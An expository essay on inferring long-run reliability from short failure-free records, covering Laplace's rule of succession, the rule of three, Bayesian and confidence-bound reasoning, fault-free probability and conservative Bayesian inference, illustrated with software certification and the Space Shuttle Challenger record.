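# Inferring long-run reliability from a short record of good behaviour

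## The question, and what must be assumed to answer it

Inferring long-run reliability from a short record means deciding how far to rely on the continued good behaviour of a system, an institution or a person that has behaved well for a limited time. Engineers face this problem when they certify aircraft software, and employers face it at the end of a probation period. Suppose a control system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and its owner wants to run it for 10,000 more. The record is the hours or trials observed and the failures seen in them, and in this case it is failure-free. The prediction period is the 10,000 hours ahead. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered almost the same case in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked how much confidence 1,000 failure-free test hours justify in safety-critical software, and noted that a failure-free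 record is the best result operational testing alone can give.

When the owner asks whether the system is reliable, she may mean any of four things:

- Will the next trial (here, the next hour) succeed?
- Will the whole prediction period pass without a failure?
- How low is the failure rate?
- Will the system never fail?

People most easily confuse the chance that a system succeeds on its next trial with the chance that it succeeds on every trial over a whole period. Suppose a system has a 99.9% chance of success on each trial, independently of the others. The probability of 1,000 successes in a row is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. So a system that will almost certainly succeed on its next trial will probably fail at least once in its next 1,000. Over 10,000 trials, the chance of no failures falls to about 1 in 22,000. For a 90% chance of 1,000 straight successes, the system may fail no more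 than about once in 9,500 trials.

A very low failure rate can be misleading in the same way. Civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

"Never" is a stronger claim still. Bertrand Russell explained why in *On Induction*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). If a general law holds, the next case must obey it, but the next case can obey it without the law holding, so the law is always less probable. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, gives figures that show how wide the gap can be. They assume 5,000 years of sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, and one classical way of representing complete ignorance, which is the one behind the rule of succession.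 The odds on a sunrise tomorrow are then 1,826,214 to one. The probability of a sunrise on every day of the next 4,000 years is only 0.56, and the probability of sunrises for ever is zero. The last figure is zero because the starting assumption gave an endless run of sunrises zero probability, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

### Rates, priors and bounds

The failure rate, or hazard, is the chance of failing in the next small unit of time, given no failure so far. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour, about one in every 10,000 systems still working will fail in the next hour. The survival function S(t) is the probability that no failure has happened by time t. IEEE's *Hazard Function* relates the two as S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard added up from time zero to t. With a steady hazard of 1 in 10,000 per hour, H is 0.1 after 1,000 hours and 1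 after 10,000 hours, so the probability of survival is about 90% at the first point and 37% at the second.

A process is stationary when its chance of failure does not change over time. For example, if the risk of failure is 1 in 10,000 in hour 500, it is also 1 in 10,000 in hour 10,500. Under that assumption, any failure rate above zero makes failure certain eventually, so a process will never fail only if its rate is exactly zero.

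The table sets the owner's record beside four possible constant rates.

| True failure rate per hour | Chance of 1,000 failure-free hours | Chance that the next 10,000 are failure-free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

The record barely distinguishes between the failure rates in the lower three rows, but those rates imply very different chances of failure during the prediction period. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour produces the owner's clean record nine times in ten, and then fails during the prediction period more often than not.

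To turn the record into a probability for each row, the owner has to say how probable each row was before she saw the record. These probabilities are her prior, and the updated ones are her posterior. Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the record under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose she allows only two possibilities, a good system that fails at a rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour and a bad one that fails at 1 in 1,000, and thinks them equally likely. The clean record had a 99% chance under the first and a 37% chance under the second, so her posterior probability for the good system is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.37), or about 73%. Her probability that the next hour passes safely is then 99.97%, and her probability that the next 10,000 hours all pass safely is about 66%.

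An owner who was 90% confident at the start that she had the good system, perhaps because she knew the maker, would end at 96% and would put the chance of 10,000 clean hours at 87%. The two owners saw the same 1,000 hours and differ only in what they believed beforehand. A record this short is not enough to make them agree.

A confidence bound needs no prior. It is a limit computed by a method that is wrong in no more than a stated share of repeated uses, such as 5%. If a system with a constant failure rate runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3 in 1,000 per hour, because a system with a higher rate would get through 1,000 hours less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that this particular system's rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, a survey of the philosophical debate, reports the philosopher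 Ian Hacking's distinction that a procedure can be "usually right" without its result being "credible on each occasion of use". Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian approach because it gives a single probability for the event the system's owner cares about, and they accept that the owner must then state and defend a prior. They add that the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless that prior is extremely strong.

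### Hume's problem and Russell's chicken

All these figures depend on the assumption that future hours of operation will be like past ones. David Hume asked in 1739, and again more briefly in 1748, what could justify that assumption. Henderson calls it the Uniformity Principle and sets out Hume's argument as a dilemma. Reasoning alone cannot establish the principle, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes, and experience cannot establish it either, because every argument from experience already relies on it. If an owner replies that systems with clean records have generally gone on to serve well, that is another past record, and relying on it requires the same assumption. Hume accepted that people draw such inferences, but he attributed them to custom, a habit of mind that no argument supports.

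Russell gives the example of a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. On the morning he killed it, the man's record was free of failures and longer than it had ever been. Russell commented that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have helped the chicken.

The chicken had only repetition to reason from. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who proposed the sunrise odds, warned in the next sentence that they are far higher for someone who understands what governs days and seasons. Zabell complains that people usually quote the odds without this warning. Knowing the mechanism raises confidence in the sunrise above what the count supports, whereas knowing why farmers feed poultry would have lowered the chicken's confidence.

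### Exchangeability

People who have to make decisions about a control system cannot wait for an answer to Hume's problem of induction, but they can state exactly what they are assuming. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti supplied the most useful way to do this. Like Hume, de Finetti (1969) held in *Initial Probabilities* that nothing about the future follows logically from past experience alone. Someone has to add a judgement, and the one he proposed is exchangeability.

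Trials are exchangeable for a person who judges that their order carries no information. Every sequence with the same number of failures then has the same probability. With three trials and one failure, the failure is as likely to come first as second or last. The judgement must cover future trials as well as those already seen, because this connects the record to the forecast. If swapping trial 400 with trial 4,000 would make no difference, the trials in the record can be treated as a random sample from the whole run, and their frequency of failure is evidence about the rest. Henderson describes exchangeability as a natural way to formalise Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future.

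De Finetti proved that exchangeable beliefs about an infinite sequence of yes-or-no outcomes amount to a mixture of independent coin-tossing experiments, as Poirier (2010) summarises the result in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*. Anyone who judges the trials exchangeable must therefore reason as if a coin of fixed but unknown bias produced them, and must have some prior over the bias. Zabell points out that after enough trials this person will expect future frequencies close to the observed one, almost regardless of the prior, though the two owners' 1,000 hours were not enough for that.

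Even if the trials are judged exchangeable, whether a clean record is reassuring depends on the prior. Suppose a buyer knows that a box of 1,000 fuses contains exactly one dud, and tests them in random order. The draws are exchangeable, yet each good fuse makes it more likely that the next is the dud, and after 999 good ones the last is certain to be bad. The Victorian logician John Venn objected to the rule of succession by citing cases where past success lowers the chance of future success. Zabell notes that de Finetti's more general version covers them.

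Exchangeability fails if it would matter that two trials changed places. It would matter if there were a trend, as with a pump whose bearings are wearing, which fails more often late than early. It would also matter if there were a sudden change, such as a software update at hour 1,001 that in effect creates a different system. Dates can matter too. A program that mishandles 29 February fails only on that day, and 1,000 hours of continuous running, which is about six weeks, may not include it. Finally, a driver may keep to the speed limit only where there are cameras, in which case a watched trip is not interchangeable with an unwatched one.

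A failure-free record doesn't help check for any of these. When a record contains failures, their spacing may show that they are bunching or thinning out. But a thousand successes look the same in any order, whether the failure rate is steady, rising slowly or about to jump. Judging the trials exchangeable therefore requires knowing how the system works and what is about to change. The man had such knowledge about the chicken's days, so they were not exchangeable for him even though they seemed so to the chicken.

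### Counting exposure instead of hours

One weaker version of the assumption is partial exchangeability, under which the order of trials of the same kind carries no information, but different kinds of trial may have different failure rates. The owner then has to decide what counts as a trial and which kind each trial is, and hours of operation are often the wrong unit.

Littlewood and Strigini give the example of flight-control electronics, where safety-related failures are most probable at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour. A thousand hours of ten-hour flights include 100 landings, while a thousand hours of one-hour flights include 1,000. A nuclear reactor's emergency shut-down system is a more extreme case, since it acts only when something else has gone wrong. Its natural measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that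 it fails on a single occasion of use. If the reactor runs for 1,000 hours without an emergency, the shut-down system is never used, so the absence of failures is no evidence that it would work.

The conditions of use matter as much as the number of uses. Littlewood and Strigini say that to predict reliability in service from a test, the test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs the system will receive in service. Strictly, reliability is a property of a product in a particular environment, and they observe that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. A bridge builder can make up for a short test by overloading the structure, because a bridge that holds twice the ordinary load will hold the ordinary one. This doesn't work for software, because it tends to fail on specific and unobvious combinations of events, and running it harder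 does not take it through more of them.

Some of those combinations are very rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Any one such fault has roughly 1 chance in 44,000 of causing an error in 1,000 hours, so a system could contain a great many of them and still have a clean record over that period.

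A record of 1,000 hours can mean one machine running for six weeks or 1,000 machines running for an hour each. The two are equivalent only if the failure rate does not depend on how long a machine has been on. For example, a program that slowly fills its memory and crashes on the third day would pass all 1,000 one-hour runs.

So before applying any formula, the owner should ask how many start-ups, alarms and peak loads her 1,000 hours contained, and how many the next 10,000 will contain. If the record contains two peak loads and the prediction period will contain forty, she has to forecast forty trials from a record of two.

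## What a failure-free record shows if the failure rate is constant

Suppose the owner of the control system has decided what counts as a trial and is satisfied that the next 10,000 hours will resemble the first 1,000. The failure rate is constant, and it is the only thing she does not know. A short record supports stronger conclusions about reliability here than it would if the system might change, but they are still weaker than most people expect.

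### The rule of succession

Laplace began from a prior on which every chance of success between 0 and 1 is equally likely. We can derive his result by picturing points thrown uniformly at random onto a line from 0 to 1. The first point is a marker, and its position is the unknown chance of success. Each later point represents a trial, which succeeds if the point lands to the left of the marker. If the marker is at 0.9, for example, each trial succeeds with probability 0.9.

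After n successes, the marker is the rightmost of n + 1 points. The next trial adds another point. All n + 2 points fall at random in the same way, so the new one has a 1 in n + 2 chance of being the rightmost, which would be a failure. The probability that the next trial succeeds is therefore (n + 1)/(n + 2).

The same picture also gives the probability that the next m trials all succeed, given that the first n did. Before any trials, the marker had a 1 in n + 1 chance of ending up to the right of all n points, and a 1 in n + m + 1 chance of ending up to the right of all n + m. Dividing the second chance by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

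After ten successes in a row, the next trial has an 11/12 (92%) chance of success, but the chance that the next ten all succeed is 11/21 (52%). After 1,000 successes in a row, the chance of failure on the next trial is about 1 in 1,000, but the chance of 10,000 more successes in a row is 9%.

Littlewood and Strigini apply the rule to methods of building software. Suppose a company's method has produced an ultra-reliable system all ten times it was used, and the assessor knew nothing about the method beforehand. There is still a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh system will fall short. They think even this estimate is probably optimistic, because a new project is rarely similar enough to the old ones.

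When the record is very short, Laplace's estimate depends mostly on his prior. It gives a 1 in 2 chance of failure on the first trial and, after one success, a 1 in 3 chance of failure on the second. That may suit an assessor who knows nothing about the system, but it is too pessimistic for something familiar like a new kettle, which we already expect to work.

### The rule of three

A confidence bound avoids the prior. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

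(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, if 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a particular bad reaction, the upper bound on the frequency of that reaction is 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

If the record contains one failure, the bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing at most one failure drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05 gives a bound of about 4.7/n. With two failures it is about 6.3/n. Over 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.30% with no failures, 0.47% with one and 0.63% with two.

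The table turns these formulas round to show how many trials it takes to support a given failure probability.

| Failure probability | Failure-free trials for Laplace's rule to give this chance of failure next time | Trials for a 95% bound, no failures | Trials for a 95% bound, one failure | Trials for a 95% bound, two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 98 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 998 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
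| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,998 | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

Confidence grows slowly because halving the bound on the failure rate takes twice as many failure-free trials. At one trial an hour, three million trials take about 340 years. Researchers have used the same arithmetic to calculate the very long test distances needed for self-driving cars.

### Even odds of lasting as long again

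The owner's record is in hours, so she needs a continuous-time version of these results, which Littlewood and Strigini derive. They assume a constant failure rate λ, so the chance of running for t hours without failure is exp(−λt). They describe the assessor's prior over λ with a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, a and b, and an average of a/b. After x failures in t0 hours, a becomes a + x and b becomes b + t0. The prior therefore works like an earlier record of a failures in b hours, to which the assessor adds the new record.

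Averaging exp(−λt) over the updated beliefs gives the probability of another t hours without failure. For a failure-free record it is:

R = ((b + t0)/(b + t0 + t))^a

An assessor who knows nothing might want to set both a and b close to zero, as if she had seen no failures in no hours. Unfortunately, this breaks down when the record is failure-free, because the resulting probabilities cannot be made to add up to one. Littlewood and Strigini instead treat every failure rate as equally likely, which corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0. The formula then becomes:

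R = t0/(t0 + t)

If t equals t0, R is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000 without failing. The assessor would need to have seen a billion failure-free hours to give even odds of a billion more.

For the owner's 10,000 hours, R is 1,000/11,000, or about 9%. For a 90% chance of no failures, she can plan for only 111 hours, and for a 99% chance, only about ten hours.

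Nearly all of the 9% comes from the possibility that the true failure rate is much lower than the average. Under the same prior, the average rate after the test is 1 in 1,000 per hour. A system with exactly that rate has only a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000 hours, so a forecast based on that single estimate would be much lower than 9%. If the system keeps running without failure, the low rates become more probable and the forecast lengthens. This pattern is related to the Lindy effect, the tendency of things with a longer past to have a longer expected future.

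The two owners who considered only two possibilities, a good system and a bad one, put the chance of 10,000 clean hours at 66% and 87%. Treating every failure rate as equally likely gives 9% from the same record, so the difference comes entirely from the prior. Treating all rates this way is a pessimistic way to represent ignorance. It has the same effect as having already seen one failure in zero hours of operation, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is "rather unrealistic". It also leaves out any fault-free probability, the probability that the system has no fault able to cause the failure.

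They therefore ask what an assessor would have to believe before a 1,000-hour test to finish it with even odds that the system will run for a million hours without failure. She would have to be almost as confident before the test as after it. A prior with a = 0.11 and b = 837 leads to even odds after the test, but it already gives the system a 45.8% chance beforehand, so the test raises her confidence by only about four percentage points. With a = 0.5, she has to start at 49.9%.

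### Why the two approaches roughly agree

For the owner's record, the confidence bound is 3 in 1,000 per hour, and the Bayesian calculation with equally likely rates gives the same number. The confidence calculation uses the probability that a system with failure rate L would run for t0 hours without failing, which is exp(−L × t0). Under the flat prior, the posterior probability that the rate is above L has the same formula, so both probabilities drop to 5% at L = 3/t0. For separate trials, the two calculations differ by a single trial.

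The Bayesian's 95% still describes this system, while the classical statistician's describes his method and holds only if he sticks to his plan. Suppose he plans to run 299 trials and to conclude that the failure probability is below 1 in 100 if none fail. He sees one failure, so he extends the test to 473 trials and will accept the system if there are no more. Because this gives the system a second chance to pass, one that fails exactly 1 time in 100 will now pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The Bayesian's posterior depends only on the trials and failures she saw, not on why she stopped.

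The same record is also compatible with far lower failure rates, so neither bound is an estimate of the failure rate or of the chance that the prediction period passes without failure.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached much the same conclusion by classical methods in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a typical requirement for flight software, a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers running a single copy of the system would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

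A single failure isn't enough to judge by, either. Butler and Finelli considered a test that wrongly rejects a good system 5% of the time. If the testers stop at the first failure, the test will more than half the time pass a system with ten times the failure rate. Waiting for three failures makes that mistake rare, but the expected test time is then 342 years with 10,000 copies of the system running.

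They also considered getting round the problem by fixing each bug as it appears and projecting the improvement forward. In an experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement for a system taking ten inputs a second, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

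Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli report that when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. A clean record can't justify assuming independence, because if versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failures. Testers who took this as proof of independence could overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

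They acknowledge an exception to their argument. If a system receives one input a month, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops from over a million years to 16 days. This doesn't help with flight control, which already takes in about ten inputs a second. But the exception shows that the obstacle is the number of uses a test must cover, and some systems are used rarely. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that where it can be, engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

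Regulators have dealt with this limit differently. Littlewood and Strigini quote guidance for civil avionics that sets no numerical requirement for software errors, because its drafters found no method they could trust at the level required. Under British nuclear guidelines, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is a long but possible test.

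### The Space Shuttle's first 24 flights

The Space Shuttle programme had made 24 successful flights before Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986, as the National Research Council noted in its later review of NASA's risk assessments. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 24 successes is 11.7% per flight, or about 1 in 8.5. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 26 chance of losing the next flight and a 50% chance that the next 25 all succeed.

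NASA's own estimates were much lower. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at management's figure, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose one vehicle. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take about 300,000 flights without a loss.

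Feynman noted that n flights without a failure show only that the failure probability is likely to be less than about 1/n. This is a less strict standard than the rule of three, because a vehicle that fails 1 time in 24 still has a 36% chance of completing 24 flights without a failure.

Earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets provided other evidence. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 of them, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials dismissed these figures because the rockets had carried no crew. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, the probability of success is "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

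NASA later recalculated the Shuttle's early risk using a model built on 30 years of flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk of losing crew and vehicle did not improve appreciably over the first 25 flights, so a constant failure rate is a fair description of that period. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report the model's figure for the first flight as 1 in 12. They estimate that just before the 25th flight, the risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. The model's builders knew which parts had failed, so these figures are not an independent measurement.

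| Chance of loss per flight | Where the figure comes from | Chance of 24 successful flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA management | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers | 79% |
| 1 in 26 | Laplace's rule after 24 successes | 39% |
| 1 in 12 | Retrospective estimate for the first flight | 12% |
| 1 in 8.5 | 95% upper bound after 24 successes | 5% |

The 24 successful flights could do little to settle the disagreement between managers and engineers. Suppose an observer initially thought management's figure was 100 times as likely to be right as the engineers'. The successes would have moved her odds from 100 to 1 to about 127 to 1. The loss of Challenger, which was 1,000 times as probable on the engineers' figure, would then have shifted them to about 8 to 1 in the engineers' favour. If the retrospective estimate is right, even the engineers were too optimistic.

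Columbia broke up on re-entry in 2003, and the Shuttle programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the failure rate had been constant, its 95% upper bound would be about 4.6%. But Hamlin found that the risk changed in steps, with large improvements only after events such as the two accidents had revealed its main causes. The overall rate averages over several versions of the Shuttle, so it understates the danger of the early ones.

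### Near misses

Counting each Shuttle flight only as a success or a loss leaves out most of what NASA knew. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the Shuttle's solid rocket boosters, and hot gas leaking past the rings in one joint destroyed Challenger. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected the gas to touch the rings at all.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *An Accident Rooted in History* lists the condition of the seals after each flight. NASA had flown 24 times without losing a shuttle, and it inspected the boosters from 23 of those flights, having lost the other set at sea. On 12 of the 23 flights, hot gas had eroded a seal ring or blown past one, and on two more there were signs of heat. Counting only the 12, Laplace's rule would have given a 52% chance of seal damage on the next flight.

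Managers treated the safe return of these flights as evidence that the damage was tolerable. They had some grounds for this, because Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held pressure in laboratory tests. Officials also argued that they had a safety factor of three, because one damaged ring had eroded by only a third of its radius. Feynman rejected this use of the term, writing that a bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was designed for. He also found that the formula behind the erosion estimates fitted the data it was based on so poorly that erosion of twice the predicted depth was quite possible.

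The 12 safe returns with damaged seals are evidence only about how often the Shuttle is lost when a seal is damaged. By the same method as before, they put the 95% upper bound on that rate at about 22%. With damage on about half of all flights, management's figure of 1 in 100,000 can be right only when no more than about 1 case of damage in 50,000 leads to a loss. Twelve cases are far too few to show that the rate is that low.

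Near misses can also show that the failure rate is not constant, which a run of successes cannot. Only one of the first eight sets of boosters inspected had erosion or gas leakage, but from the tenth flight, in February 1984, 11 out of 15 did. NASA had raised the air pressure it used to check the joints for leaks, and engineers at both NASA and Thiokol suspected that the air was blowing holes in the putty that shielded the rings.

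The damage also varied with temperature. According to an extract from the Commission's findings printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986), rings showed heat damage on every launch below 61°F, but on only four of the 21 launches at or above it. These counts match the Commission's list for the joints between booster segments, the kind that failed on Challenger. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all three launches below 61°F would be among the seven with damage is about 2%. Challenger took off at 36°F, 15 degrees colder than any earlier launch, so none of the 24 successful flights had tested the seals at such a low temperature.

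How many failures a record shows depends on what its keepers count as a failure. Feynman found this problem in the Space Shuttle's main engines, where turbine blades kept cracking. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies civil aircraft engines, counts a cracked blade as a failure. NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and Feynman wrote, "With this definition no engine has yet failed."

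## Prior evidence and the possibility that a system has no fault

When the owner of the control system treated every failure rate as equally likely, she found only a 9% chance of another 10,000 hours without failure. That prior leaves out the possibility, which engineers take seriously, that the system has no fault and will never fail.

### Giving "never" a positive probability

Laplace's rule gives a system no chance of succeeding for ever, however long its record. Laplace spread his prior evenly over every probability of success from 0 to 1. A system that never fails has a probability of exactly 1, which is a single point in that range. A point has no width, so it gets no share of the prior.

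The Victorian mathematician Augustus De Morgan noticed that Laplace's rule of succession has odd consequences. Under the rule, after 100 successes, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 trials all succeeding. De Morgan called this "at variance with all our notions" (quoted in Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*). He treated Laplace's figures as minimums that other knowledge, such as a belief in general laws, could raise.

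In three articles published between 1919 and 1923, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving a general law a positive prior probability of its own. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, credit them with the idea and credit the biologist J. B. S. Haldane with an important step in 1932 towards making it a working calculation.

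Haldane's version is easiest to follow with half the prior probability on "never fails" and the other half spread evenly over all possible chances of success, as Laplace's whole prior was. If the system never fails, a record of r successes is certain. Otherwise, the record has probability 1/(r + 1), the chance that Laplace's marker ends up to the right of r other points. The record therefore moves the odds on "never fails" from 1:1 to (r + 1):1. After ten successes, the probability that the system never fails is 11/12. The chance that the next 11 trials all succeed is 23/24, or 96%, compared with 50% under Laplace's rule.

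If the owner counts each of her 1,000 hours as a trial, this prior gives her a 99.9% chance of 10,000 more successes. That is far too generous, because the half of the prior that covers faulty systems treats all failure rates as equally likely. A faulty system would then fail half the time on average, so even a few successes nearly rule it out. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, call the apparent caution of this prior "deceptive", because assuming that faulty systems fail often leads to optimistic predictions once a system has passed the test.

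Suppose instead that the owner expects a faulty system to fail about once in 1,000 trials. Under a more general formula from Wagenmakers and colleagues, her 1,000 successes then only double the odds that the system never fails, raising the probability from 50% to 67%. The chance of 10,000 more successes is 72%. So the answer depends on both how likely she thinks a fault is and how often she thinks a faulty system would fail.

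### Fault-free probability

Software suits this approach because a program that handles a set of circumstances correctly will do so whenever exactly the same circumstances recur. It fails only if it contains a fault and something triggers that fault. Strigini and Povyakalo count only faults that would make the software break a safety requirement in its intended use, so a misspelt menu would not count. The fault-free probability, f, is the assessor's probability that the software contains no such fault.

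A fault-free program will survive any period of use, so the chance of surviving is never less than f, the probability that the program has no faults. Suppose a system will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime, and its owner wants to be 90% sure that it will handle them all. She could show that it fails no more than about once in 100,000 demands, which by the rule of three would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, or she could show that f is at least 90%.

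Few people would accept a system only because it probably has no fault. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine aircraft software with a 90% chance of having no catastrophic fault and, if it has one, a 1% chance of failing on each flight. Passengers would want evidence that even a faulty version rarely fails, and a record of safe flights can provide it.

To combine the two kinds of evidence, suppose that a faulty system fails with probability q on each trial. The chance of r successes is f, for the case with no fault, plus (1 − f)(1 − q)^r, for the case with one. The chance of r successes followed by n more has the same form with n + r in place of r. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of n more successes after r:

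R = [f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^(n+r)] / [f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^r]

The assessor doesn't know q, but she can look for the value that makes R smallest, which lies between the extremes. If q is large, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed already, so the clean record shows that this one is probably fault-free. If q is tiny, even a faulty system will probably get through the next n trials.

For f = 0.9 and n = r, the worst q is about 0.72/r. After 1,000 successes, the worst case is therefore a system that fails about once in 1,390 trials. It had a 49% chance of passing the first 1,000 trials and has the same chance of passing the next 1,000. R is still 97.4%, because the assessor considered a fault unlikely before the trials began.

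The table shows the worst-case R for longer prediction periods.

| Fault-free probability before the record | Next period as long as the record | 10 times as long | 100 times as long | 1,000 times as long | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 51.6% | 50.2% | 50% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% | 90.1% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 99% |

As the period gets longer, the worst q gets smaller, and a record of r trials provides less evidence about it. The result falls towards f, the assessor's starting value.

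The same formula works for continuous running. If the control system's owner begins with f = 0.9, then after 1,000 clean hours she has at least a 92.7% chance of 10,000 more. That is much better than 9%, but she already had at least a 90% chance before the test.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Searching for the worst q is a simple case of conservative Bayesian inference. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, after a dispute over Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Its computer-based protection system was originally required to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, and the regulators accepted the system on that basis. At one stage the reasoning seemed to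 be that if assessors were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues asked when this reasoning is justified.

The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, then considers every prior consistent with them. Suppose she states only that she is 99% confident that a system fails on at most 1 in 2,000 demands. Before any testing, the worst such prior assigns 99% probability to a failure rate of exactly 1 in 2,000 and 1% to a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about 1 in 95. To guarantee a chance of no more than 1 in 1,000 by the same reasoning, she would need, for example, to be 99.91% confident that the system fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands.

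She then updates every one of these priors on the record and looks for the one that gives the worst forecast. There are infinitely many priors, but she can narrow the search by replacing any group of possible failure probabilities with a single one that had the same chance of producing the clean record. This never improves the forecast, because the systems in the original group that get through the record are mostly the better ones, so as a group they do better afterwards than the replacement. The worst prior must therefore consist of a few single failure probabilities, and she only has to find their values.

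In the example, a single success rules out a system that always fails. After 50 successes, the most pessimistic assumption is that the remaining 1% of prior probability sits at a failure probability of about 1 in 50, and the chance of failure on the next demand drops to about 1 in 1,750. The assessor reports that figure without claiming to believe the prior behind it.

Which prior is worst depends on the question being asked. Bishop and colleagues warn against compounding the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand over a system's lifetime. The assessor has to search again for the prior that is worst for the whole lifetime.

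The method also limits how good the forecast can get. In this example it never gets better than 1 in 2,000, however many successes the assessor sees, because the worst prior puts all the good systems at exactly that figure. The limit disappears if she gives "no fault" any positive probability. Enough successes will then bring the probability that the system has no fault close to 1.

### Records that contain failures

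A single failure proves that the system has a fault, so the probability that it is fault-free drops to zero. If the assessor stated only f, the prior probability of no fault, then the worst prior consistent with it assigns all the remaining probability to a system that almost always fails, and the forecast drops to zero too. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this result on the grounds that when a product with a reputation for perfection fails, its makers normally withdraw it and look for the cause, and the old argument for trusting it no longer applies.

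This result is harsh, though, for a system that has failed once in 100,000 demands. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extended the method to records with failures. They show that the assessor must specify more beforehand, dividing the possible failure probabilities into at least three ranges and giving a probability for each. Her evidence must suggest that the system is very reliable but not perfect.

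The method assigns all the probability in the lowest range of failure rates to a rate of zero, which the observed failure rules out. It assigns the probability in the next range to that range's upper end, which sets a ceiling on the forecast. If the upper end is 1 in 100,000, no number of successes can raise the chance of 10,000 more above 90.5%. If it is 1 in 1,000, the ceiling is about 1 in 22,000.

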